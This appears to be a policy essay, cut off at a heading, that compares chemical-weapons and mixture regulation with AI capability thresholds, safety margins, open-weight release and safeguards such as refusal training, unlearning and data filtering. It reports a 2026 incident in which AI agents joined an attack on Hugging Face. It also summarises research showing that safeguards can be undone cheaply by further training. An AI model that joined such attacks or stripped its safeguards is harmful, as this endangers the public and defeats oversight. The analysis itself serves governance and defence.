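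Groups of models have also acted together outside planned tests. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that models can work together, but not how much they gain by it. Part of a group's advantage may come just from making more attempts. If ten copies of a model work separately and each has a 9 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 61 per cent.

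To show that cooperation helps, testers would have to compare the group with the same number of separate attempts, using the same total computing. They would also need to test each kind of model alone, since the best one might do just as well without the others.

### Which mixture rules suit AI

Of the principles for classifying chemical mixtures, the preference for testing the whole applies best to AI systems. AI testers need such tests even more than chemical suppliers do, because they have no reliable formula for working out a system's hazards from its parts. But a model with 20 optional tools can run with more than a million different sets of them (2²⁰), so testers cannot test every combination and have to concentrate on those that seem most dangerous.

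Some bridging principles could reduce this work. Batching suits AI well, since two copies of the same software are more alike than two batches of paint, though an online tool can change while keeping the same name. Interpolation could also be useful. If a system gets the same grade with web search alone as with web search, a database and a calculator, it will probably get that grade with web search and the calculator.

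The rule on similar mixtures is riskier. The handwriting model and the translation model have the same overall score, but replacing the translation model with a second copy of the handwriting model would reduce the system's success rate from 81 to 9 per cent, and reversing the change would raise it from 9 to 81 per cent. Dilution has no good equivalent, because adding water weakens a poison, while connecting a harmless calculator may make a model more capable.

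AI parts also have no concentration. A system might use a tool in only one step out of a thousand, but that could be the step it would otherwise fail. Concentration limits therefore make no sense for AI, but the EU rule on carcinogens contains a useful principle, that one dangerous ingredient can be enough. If OpenAI has rated a model High in biology, a product containing that model could start with the same rating. As under the EU rule, a reassuring test of the product would not be enough to remove the rating, because a product can fail at a dangerous task 60 times in a row and still succeed on rare occasions.

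The rules on synergy and antagonism would work in a similar way. A plausible reason to expect two parts to strengthen each other would be enough to require a new test, but a company that wanted a lower grade because one part weakens another would need good evidence. In AI, though, synergy is much of the reason for combining parts, so testers should expect it more often than toxicologists do.

Companies would also have to retest after significant changes. Further training or merging two models produces new weights, much as a chemical reaction produces a new substance. Adding a tool is more like mixing because the weights stay the same, but it can change what the system can do just as much. Whether a change requires a new test should therefore depend on its likely effect, not on whether it alters the weights. A new model version or access to laboratory equipment would require one, but a new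 screen layout would not.

### Who should test the assembled system

Chemical law makes the companies that put a product on the market largely responsible for classifying it. Under the European Union regulation, manufacturers, importers and companies that use chemicals in their business must classify a mixture before they sell it. Companies that buy chemicals for use in their business may rely on the supplier's classification only if they don't change the composition. If they do, such as by adding an ingredient, they must classify the result themselves. The regulation also requires companies along the supply chain to cooperate.

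Gipiškis and colleagues describe a similar chain for AI, in which an upstream provider develops a model and a downstream provider sells a product that contains it. If the chemical rule applied, a company that connected a general-purpose model to a specialised biological model and sold the result would have to test the combination. A shop that resold the product unchanged could rely on those tests.

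The company that assembles a system knows best what is in it, but may be unable to test it properly. A worst-case test needs a version of the model that does not refuse, and often only the model's developer can provide one. A small company may also have no experts in biological weapons. Giving the developer a duty to cooperate would help. The developer could test the assembled system for its customer, or give the customer's testers secure access to the version without refusals. It could also share the model's scores for each step of a task, since an overall score isn't enough to predict how the model will perform alongside other parts.

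The developer would still have to test the model itself before selling it. The European Union requires laboratories to test a chemical in the forms in which it is sold and can reasonably be expected to be used. For a general-purpose model, that would mean testing it with common additions such as web search, code execution and free scientific software. The developer cannot foresee every product built on the model, but it has little excuse for leaving out tools that thousands of customers are likely to connect.

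Chemical law has exemptions that would be harder to justify for AI. The EU regulation does not apply to substances that researchers use under controlled conditions and that never go on the market. An AI company might connect its best model to powerful tools for its own staff long before it sells the combined system, which is partly why OpenAI's framework can require safeguards for internal use. EU law also does not count consumers as downstream users, so people who mix two cleaning products at home have no duty to classify the result. Instead, bleach bottles carry a warning against mixing, because some combinations give off toxic gas. Such warnings protect people who want to avoid harm, but a similar warning on an AI model would not stop someone who connected it to a tool in order to cause harm.

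A user can also combine models by hand, asking one company's model to transcribe the medieval letter and then pasting the text into another company's model for translation. Each company could correctly report that its model completes only 9 per cent of such tasks, and neither would have sold the combination, which completes 81 per cent. If the task were dangerous, testing each company's products separately could miss what the models can do together.

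A government testing institute with access to several companies' models would be best placed to look for such combinations. It could not test every combination, but it could compare the models' scores at each step of a dangerous task and start with pairs in which one model is strong where the other is weak.

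## Chemical weapons precursors and AI models close to a danger threshold

Two chemicals of modest toxicity can react to form a weapon, so arms control has to cover ingredients as well as finished poisons, even though industry uses many of these ingredients every day. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, grades chemicals by how close they are to a weapon and how much peaceful use they have. AI developers face a similar problem, because two models that are harmless separately can form a dangerous system, and a model that scores just below a capability threshold might cross it after a small change.

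### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. The definition applies regardless of the chemical's origin or method of production, and it sets no LD50 limit. A precursor is any reactant that takes part in producing a toxic chemical, at any stage and by any method. Read literally, the definition of a precursor includes many of the chemicals in an ordinary factory.

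Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, and police may use them for law enforcement, including riot control.

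Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. Under the criterion, a cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is not a chemical weapon, but an identical cylinder is one if its owner intends to release the gas in a village. Chlorine's toxicity is intrinsic under the duplicate test because identical cylinders share it, but its status as a weapon is not.

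Intentions are hard to prove, so the condition about types and quantities matters a great deal in practice. A laboratory that tests gas masks has a permitted reason to hold a few grams of a nerve agent, but not several tonnes, whatever it says it plans to do with them. The criterion also covers chemicals not yet invented, so a new poison invented to attack people is a chemical weapon from the start.

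### Three schedules

A rule this broad gives inspectors little idea of where to look. The Convention therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may check. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states explicitly that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. It gives these criteria for adding a chemical:

| Schedule | Danger | Closeness to a weapon, for precursors | Peaceful use |
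|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or it has high potential for such use | Used in the "final single technological stage" of making a Schedule 1 toxic chemical | Little or none |
| 2 | Toxic enough, with other properties, that it could serve as a weapon | Used in one of the reactions at the final stage of making a more dangerous listed chemical, or otherwise important in producing one | Not produced in large commercial quantities |
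| 3 | Someone has produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or it might serve as one | Important in producing certain chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2 | May be produced in large commercial quantities |

Officials have to take these criteria into account, but there is no formula for combining them. A chemical can also enter Schedule 1 if its structure closely resembles that of a listed one and it probably has similar properties.

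Suppose a manufacturer turns A into B, B into C, and C into a weapon, D. Turning C into D is the final single technological stage. Someone who has C is one stage from the weapon, while someone who has A is three stages away. The final stage counts wherever it takes place, even inside a shell, so it includes the mixing in binary weapons, which combine two chemicals only shortly before or during use.

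A chemical's schedule depends on its commercial use as well as on how close it is to being a weapon. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War and needs no further processing to be used as a weapon, but it is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers use large quantities of it to make plastics. Strict limits would disrupt that industry.

The amount at which a country has to start declaring production rises steeply from one schedule to the next.

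| Chemical | Yearly amount at which declarations begin |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1, made in a research laboratory | 100 grams |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne at a site, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes at a site |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes at a site, or over 30 tonnes at a plant for those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

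The Schedule 3 figure is in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies filling in declarations. The figures for unlisted chemicals come from treaty text reproduced by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention. The UK government (2016) explains that plants making unlisted chemicals matter because of their "versatile production capabilities". A plant that makes a harmless product could switch to a harmful one.

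Schedule 1 chemicals also have absolute limits. A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, a country may send them only to another member of the Convention, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Each country must carry out most of its production at a single small facility. Under the rules quoted by NACWC, no reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500. Schedule 2 chemicals have no such limits, but according to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the treaty's inspection rules, countries must report how much of each they produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported.

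### The first new entries in 22 years

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. Soviet chemists had developed these agents decades earlier, and one of the scientists had revealed the programme before the Convention came into force, but Novichok agents were still not in Schedule 1 at the time of the attack. In November 2019 member countries voted to add three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, including Novichok agents. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that this was the first amendment to the schedules since 1997.

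Using a Novichok agent to poison someone was already banned under the general purpose criterion, so the delay in listing these agents affected only declarations and inspections. While they were unlisted, a plant making them for a permitted purpose did not have to declare them below 30 tonnes a year. Once they were in Schedule 1, the threshold for a research laboratory was 100 grams.

Adding a chemical is fairly simple once governments agree. OPCW (2020) told countries to apply the existing Schedule 1 rules to the new entries, so nobody had to negotiate separate duties. Listing whole families also makes the schedules harder to evade, because a small change to a molecule does not take it off the list. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* describes an edition covering 2,236 scheduled chemicals countries had declared by the end of 2023, of which 84 came from the new entries in Schedule 1.

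### When is a model a precursor?

By analogy, an AI model would be a precursor if it is below a capability threshold but a modest change would take it over. This can be written as

c(M) < T ≤ R(M, B)

Here c(M) is the capability of the unmodified model M, and T is the threshold. R(M, B) is the highest capability that someone could reach by modifying M with a budget B of money, computing and expert time. The budget has to be limited because enough further training could turn almost any model into a dangerous one. The limit restricts the category to models close to the threshold, just as the word "final" in "final single technological stage" restricts precursors to those used in the last stage of production.

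Suppose the threshold is a 60 per cent success rate at some dangerous task, and the budget is one month's work by a small team (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Success rate now | Best rate within the budget | Precursor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 55% | No |
| Y | 30% | 65% | Yes |

X scores higher, but Y is closer to the threshold in the sense that matters to an attacker. A safety margin based only on current scores would rank the two models in the wrong order.

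A model could cross the threshold through better elicitation, an added tool or further training, and each shows something different about the original model. If a clearer prompt is enough, the model probably had the capability already and the testers missed it. The Convention draws a similar line between processing a chemical, for example by purifying it, and producing one through a reaction. Purifying a weak solution of poison makes it more dangerous without creating any new poison.

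Giving a model a tool is more like assembling a binary weapon from its two parts. Further training is the closest match to a chemical reaction, and it is the hardest change to judge in advance. Chemists can often predict the product of a known reaction, but AI developers usually have to do the training to find out what the new model can do.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can decide whether customers may train it further, but it has no such control over a model with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and change. Two identical sets of weights have the same R(M, B) for a fixed budget and fixed techniques, so the quantity passes the duplicate test. But attackers' budgets and techniques change. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that thresholds may need to change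 quickly as the cost of retraining open models falls.

### The margins that companies have used

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning an improvement equivalent to training the model with six times the computing power. Anthropic intended its tests to detect danger at least that far ahead, and it repeated them after every fourfold increase. A model with exactly a sixfold margin at one test would therefore still have a 1.5-fold margin at the next (6 ÷ 4).

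In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and it dropped the sixfold figure from the next version of the policy.

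The fourfold trigger stayed, alongside the six-month limit on accumulated improvements in elicitation. The company measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. At the average pace that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, computing power and algorithms together improved about 11.8-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8). A fourfold rise would then take

ln 4 / ln 11.8 ≈ 0.56 years

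or just under seven months, so the two triggers were roughly in step. But a company training a much larger model could pass the fourfold mark in a single project.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also had two less visible margins. Assessors had to allow for the possibility that a customer would modify the model through the company's training service, or that a thief would steal it in the months after testing and develop it further. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger precautions were in place. In effect, the permitted increase became smaller as the model approached the threshold, much as the permitted quantity of a chemical falls from Schedule 3 to Schedule 1.

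None of these numerical triggers is still in force. The fourfold and six-month triggers appear only in the record of past changes in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, however much its models have improved. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, but gives no figure for "significantly". For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it promises to publish the analysis within 30 days.

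One advantage of the new system is that outsiders can easily check a calendar deadline, whereas only Anthropic could calculate effective compute. But the reports don't fully replace the earlier margin, which was supposed to give the company time to strengthen its precautions before a model became dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the reports give Anthropic a way to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even if the company decides to proceed.

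In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although its policy required this only above the threshold. This resembles a Schedule 2 duty, a milder obligation for something that is probably close to the threshold. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic raises the possibility of adding earlier or easier thresholds for automated research, with less demanding precautions.

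It is also doubtful how smoothly capabilities grow. In the chapter on misalignment in its Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)

The company says one limit of its argument is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A fourfold margin offers little protection if most of the improvement comes in the last small step.

Raman and colleagues recommend wide margins for this reason, especially for open weights, which a company cannot recall once people have downloaded them. When a threshold is set at the level of human experts, they suggest a limit for open models about halfway to that level. This rule is simple and cautious, but it still relies on current scores, so it could let through a model like Y if its score were below the halfway mark.

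Raman and colleagues also point out that a company can compare either its best estimate or the upper end of its uncertainty range with the threshold. Suppose the limit for uplift is 20 percentage points, and a trial finds 12, with a confidence interval from 2 to 22, so that only the upper end exceeds the limit. They would then want a larger trial. The width of the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants, so if the estimate stayed at 12, bringing the upper end down to 20 would take about 56 per cent more people ((10 ÷ 8)² ≈ 1.56).

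### OpenAI's worst-case study of open weights

OpenAI tried to measure reachable capability directly before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they were most worried about misuse. They then compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other developers' open-weight models.

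The specially trained versions did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The argument for release can be written as a chain:

R(gpt-oss, B) < c(o3) < T

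Here B is the effort that OpenAI put in, and T is the High threshold. The first comparison is the study's main strength, because a company with OpenAI's expertise could probably get more out of the model than most attackers. The second comparison depends on an earlier judgement about o3, and the chain does not show how far o3 was from the threshold.

The comparison with other open models measures only how much the release would add to what people could already download. The baseline for that uplift keeps shifting as the rival models do, which Raman and colleagues call a slippery slope.

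The result may also become outdated. The weights of gpt-oss won't change, but people may find better training methods and computing may become cheaper, so a study from August 2025 can't show what someone could make of the model with the techniques of late 2026. A similar problem arises with a chemical precursor if somebody discovers a shorter route to a weapon. Governments can then use the Convention to move the precursor to a stricter schedule and count the remaining stock, but nobody can count the copies of an open model.

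### Counting steps, tonnes and copies

Chemical control depends on several physical facts that have no counterpart in software. Chemists can count the reaction steps from a precursor to a weapon, although some steps are much harder than others. The distance from a model to a danger threshold has to be estimated. OpenAI had to do the extra training to make that estimate, and the result showed only what one team could achieve.

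Precursors are also used up. The Convention defines consumption as converting a chemical into another through a reaction, so an inspector can check a site's records with simple arithmetic:

closing stock = opening stock + produced + imported − consumed − exported

If a site starts the year with 40 tonnes, produces 100, imports 20, consumes 90 and exports 30, it should have 40 tonnes left. If an inspector finds 35, five tonnes are missing. A company whose model weights are stolen still has all its files, and the thief can make a thousand copies without more material. A one-tonne limit makes sense for nerve agents because a smaller amount can kill fewer people, but a limit on the number of copies of a model would achieve little once a malicious actor had one.

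The Schedule 1 rule against passing chemicals on to a third country applies better to AI. A developer could share model weights with a government institute or a cloud company on condition that the recipient does not pass them on. But the rule would depend on computer security and contracts, because inspectors could not detect a leaked copy by measuring what remains, as they can with chemicals.

Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to tonnes of a chemical, since large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity. Tracking it works best for finding companies that train powerful models from scratch. It works much less well for models close to a danger threshold, because the closer a model is, the less additional computing an attacker needs. Chemical inspectors have a similar difficulty with Schedule 1 chemicals, which matter even in small amounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention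 addresses this by lowering the declaration threshold to 100 grams, but an AI regulator that tried to track every small training job would be monitoring much of ordinary software development.

### A purpose test or a list

The general purpose criterion would cover new AI models and new kinds of misuse without anyone having to update a list, but it is hard to apply to models because it is unclear whose purpose counts. The owner of a chlorine cylinder usually decides what happens to it. A model can serve millions of people at once, and a developer with entirely peaceful purposes may have a few customers who want to attack a hospital. It would make little sense to call the model a weapon because of those customers, but judging it only by the developer's purposes would miss the danger.

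The criterion works better for particular uses and versions of a model. Someone who trains a model to plan a poisoning has a prohibited purpose, whether or not the model is on any list. The condition about types and quantities also helps, since a version that never refuses requests about biological weapons suits the purpose of a vetted testing team but not of a homework service. OpenAI's specially trained versions of gpt-oss were probably more hazardous than the model it released, but they had a protective purpose, like the small amounts of nerve agent that laboratories make to test gas masks. The same reasoning would require the company to make no more copies than the study needed and keep them secure.

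A list is useful because inspectors can apply it without knowing anyone's intentions. But the schedules went 22 years without a change, while AI companies release new models every few months, so a list of named models would be out of date almost immediately. A list of capabilities would last longer, and it could automatically cover modified versions of a model, as the schedules cover families of chemicals. Anthropic has moved away from specifying the exact precautions for future levels of capability, which it found "overly rigid". A regulator could still list the capabilities that call for precautions without fixing those precautions in advance.

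The Convention uses a purpose test to decide what is forbidden and lists to decide what inspectors check. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that lists alone would not be enough because weapons could re-emerge through state programmes, terrorist groups or individuals, and in converted factories or even at home. AI law could similarly ban the use or modification of any model for mass harm, but require tests only for models near or above listed thresholds. It could also copy the rule on versatile chemical plants by asking developers to declare very capable general models even if no test has found a dangerous ability.

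A purpose test's effectiveness would still depend on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model can see what its customers ask for, and a long series of requests about one pathogen may be as revealing as an unexplained tonne of a precursor. Once someone has downloaded open weights, the company has no such records of their use, and the first evidence of a prohibited purpose may be an attack. The decision to release open weights therefore has to rest mainly on what people could turn the model into.

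## Safeguards that remove a hazard and safeguards that contain it

A model's safeguards partly determine what people can turn it into. Some safeguards remove a dangerous ability, while others leave it in place and make it harder to reach. The two can look the same from outside, because someone casually seeking help with a poisoning gets none from either a model that refuses to discuss poisons or one that has no information about them. Chemical and biological regulators have faced the same problem with explosives, insoluble substances and weakened germs.

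### Wet explosives and insoluble poisons

Manufacturers make some explosives safer by wetting them with water or alcohol, diluting them or dissolving them, as the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/521* (2019) describes. The GHS classes the resulting products separately, as desensitized explosives. According to UNECE's *Desensitized explosives* (2021), they "do not mass explode and do not burn too rapidly", so they may be exempt from the main explosives class. But they still contain the explosive, so their labels warn of fire, and of a greater risk of explosion if the amount of desensitizing agent falls.

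Other hazards are much harder to release. Soluble barium salts are poisonous, but hospitals can give patients barium sulphate to drink before an X-ray of the gut because it dissolves so poorly that hardly any barium reaches the blood. Its bioavailability, the share that the body can take up, is very low. Under the GHS, a supplier need not classify a substance if conclusive experiments using internationally accepted methods show that it is not biologically available.

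Both substances contain something dangerous in a form that suppresses the danger. The first can lose its water in a warehouse, but a healthy gut won't dissolve much barium sulphate however long it stays there. It is therefore reasonable to warn people about the first substance and not the second.

### The note on packaged explosives

Packaging can suppress a hazard too. Some products show explosive properties when a laboratory tests the substance, but are not classified as explosives because the packaged product does well enough in later tests. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2013) includes a note, which the committee adopted in December 2012, stating that these products "still have explosive properties" and that suppliers should inform users of them. Users need this information for storage and handling, especially if they unpack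 or repackage the product.

The supplier puts the warning in the safety data sheet, under hazard identification and again under physical and chemical properties. The European Union's version, reproduced by REACHOnline, changes "should be informed" to "shall be informed". According to National Law Review, the United Nations revised the explosives chapter in the ninth edition of the GHS, so the current wording may differ.

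According to the note, the package can change the product's class, but the supplier must still describe what is inside.

### Weakened strains

The United States controls certain dangerous pathogens and toxins as "select agents". Under the rule in eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, a laboratory can submit scientific evidence and ask the government to exclude an attenuated (deliberately weakened) strain from these controls. The health secretary must determine that the strain does not pose a severe threat. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* lists weakened strains of the Ebola virus and the plague bacterium, among others.

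A weakened strain that has been excluded from the select-agent rules falls under them again if anyone manipulates it in a way that restores or enhances its virulence. Other requirements, such as NIH's guidelines, apply whether or not the strain is excluded.

The same regulation excludes some things because of their surroundings or quantity, such as a pathogen that nobody has collected from its natural environment, or a small amount of certain toxins. It excludes weakened strains because of their intrinsic properties. Laboratories can also exclude material by inactivating it, but they must confirm by testing that nothing viable remains. If some strains are known to be more resistant to the procedure, the laboratory must validate it on those strains. This is also a good rule for testing AI safeguards, since a filter that catches clumsy requests may miss careful ones.

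### Sorting the safeguards on AI models

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards by function, including limiting what a model can do, shaping how it behaves, monitoring its use and controlling access. The table below sorts the main safeguards by what they change.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Closest physical case | After release of the weights |
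|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | The software around the model | Packaging | The holder can leave them out |
| Access limits | Who can use the model, and for what | A locked store | They no longer apply |
| Refusal training | How the model responds to requests | A wetted explosive | Further training can often undo it cheaply |
| Unlearning | Knowledge in the finished weights | A weakened strain | Further training can often undo it |
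| Filtering the training data | What the model learns in the first place | A weakened strain | Further training can undo it, usually with more effort |

Filters and access limits are plainly containment. The model behind them has the same weights and the same abilities as before.

Refusal training is harder to place because it does change the weights. Every exact copy of the trained model will also refuse, so its tendency to refuse is intrinsic by the duplicate test. But a model that refuses has not tried, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, so the refusal doesn't show that it would fail. The Frontier Model Forum describes safety training as changing surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities. Refusal training lowers the success rate of the model as supplied, but may barely lower R(M, B), the notation used for precursors to mean the most that someone could get out of the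 model with a budget B. I would therefore call a refusing model better contained and only slightly less hazardous.

Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The Forum warns that people may be able to reverse it with modest effort, and that a model may infer the missing facts from related ones it still has.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that unlearning can also damage related useful knowledge, because hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary and concepts. The paper proposes placing a marker before hazardous sentences during further training instead of deleting them. This may preserve more useful science, but the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, so the method is another form of containment.

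### What "Deep Ignorance" removed

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from gaining the dangerous ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without most of the text on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and attacks.

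A program first searched each document for listed terms, and more than 90 per cent passed with no further check. In the stricter version, the researchers removed everything the search had flagged, about 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In the milder version, a second program judged the flagged documents during the last phase of training, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

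The researchers measured the effect with questions about harmless facts related to biological threats. Always picking the longest of the four answers in the public version of this test would score 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format that never shows the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

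They then trained the models further on relevant biology to see whether the knowledge would come back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or updates to the weights, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That was more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Harmless further training, which companies routinely use to adapt models to their own documents, didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly weakened one of the competing safeguards.

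The filtered models still did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer along with the question, because they could read facts they had not learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such a passage can also read it without a model, so the extra help may be small. It would be larger if the passage were hard to understand. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful material, worked better in this case, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack.

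Filtering also seems to suit knowledge better than behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to prompt into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can learn a propensity such as rudeness without any particular document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It lists high cost, filtering mistakes and damage to data quality as difficulties.

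### The price of putting it back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put a price on it in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The four training runs in the earlier study took about 17 hours on two processors:

17 × 2 / 4 = 8.5 processor-hours per run

If the training time is rounded up to 10 hours, the computing costs $50 at $5 an hour. So one team presents the 10,000 steps as resistance, while the other presents them as an expense almost anyone could afford. The $50 doesn't include the training text. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help, in which case the data would be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

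Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks on viral proteins but had little effect on their performance on other proteins. The gap widened as the models grew. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36 per cent as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones, compared with 99 per cent for other proteins.

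Further training on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing cost less than $80. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token of training, and each model trained on about 315 billion tokens, so the original training of the largest one took roughly

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

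Recovery took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, or about 0.4 per cent of that. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the data would not be much of an obstacle. An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), also found that people might regain abilities that developers had tried to filter out of open biological models.

These results are less discouraging for large models than the prices suggest, because the cost of recovery rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown that yet. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and measured performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) still consider filtering safer than present safeguards added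 after training. They expect that a developer could teach the removed material back fairly efficiently, while an adversary would find it quite expensive.

A filtered model is therefore more like a weakened strain than like barium sulphate, because it is less hazardous as it stands but the hazard can return. A company would need something like conclusive data from accepted methods to treat a dangerous ability as unavailable, as the GHS treats an insoluble substance. AI testers have no accepted method for showing that an ability cannot be recovered.

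### Results with and without safeguards

Suppose testers measure how often two models complete a dangerous task (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 2% |
| Q | 3% | 2% |

A customer who uses the models normally will see no difference. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the safeguards fail completely. The overall success rates are

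- P: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%
- Q: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 3% ≈ 2.1%

P depends on its safeguards, while Q hardly needs them. Someone who saw only the right-hand column could not see this difference and might spend the same amount protecting both.

This is why developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test versions of their models with reduced safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum defines the capability levels that matter as those that could enable extreme harm "if the model is deployed without additional safeguards", so a company has to know what its model can do without them. The company uses the result to determine how strong the safeguards must be.

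The other result, measured with safeguards in place, shows how well they contain the hazard. This test should also include harmless requests, because filters can block legitimate science. A report that gave only the score without safeguards would make a carefully guarded model look the same as an unguarded one.

The two results call for different kinds of safety analysis. P's 60 per cent is a hazard in the chemical sense, because it is present even when everything works. The 5 per cent chance of failure is like the chance that a car's brakes fail, and engineers have long experience estimating such risks. They would ask, for example, whether two layers of protection fail independently. If each of two filters misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests, together they miss 1 per cent when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 per cent when both miss the same ones. For this reason, the Forum recommends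 combining safeguards whose failures are uncorrelated.

A company could include its own version of the explosives note in a model's documentation. It would state that the model as supplied refuses certain requests but still has the ability to fulfil them, and explain which changes by a customer could weaken the safeguards. It could leave out any detail that would help an attacker. A business that plans to adapt the model or replace its filters needs this information, just as a chemical company needs the explosives note before it repackages an explosive.

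### Hosted models and open weights

A developer that hosts a model can monitor requests, repair a weak filter quickly, close an account or withdraw the model. Containment can work well under these conditions, as long as the weights stay secure. It is weaker if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning may undo the model's refusals.

Hosting can also turn the main weakness of data filtering into an advantage. A filtered model can still use information it reads, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, which confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model's parameters during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for vetted researchers.

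Anyone who has a model's open weights is like someone who has taken an explosive out of its package, because they decide whether to run any filters. The relevant test result is therefore the one without safeguards, together with an estimate of what further training could restore, like the one OpenAI attempted for gpt-oss. Data filtering is more useful than refusals for open-weight models because more of its effect remains after release.

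A regulator could borrow the select-agent rule and give a filtered open model lighter treatment for as long as the ability stays removed. The developer would have to supply the evidence, including the cost of restoring the ability, and anyone who restored it would take on the full duties. This would suit companies that adapt models openly but do little about a person who retrains a downloaded copy at home for less than $100, so the regulator would have to account for that risk when deciding how much to relax the rules.

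## AI systems that act without being directed to harm

Most tests of dangerous capabilities assume a person who wants to do harm and might get help from a model. That person might, for example, retrain a filtered model to restore what its developer removed. But an AI agent, which works through a task by taking many actions with tools, can do harm that nobody asked for. Unlike chemicals, which do nothing by choice, AI agents need a measure besides capability, because two systems that can do the same damage may differ greatly in how often they do it unasked.

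### Propensity, capability and malfunction

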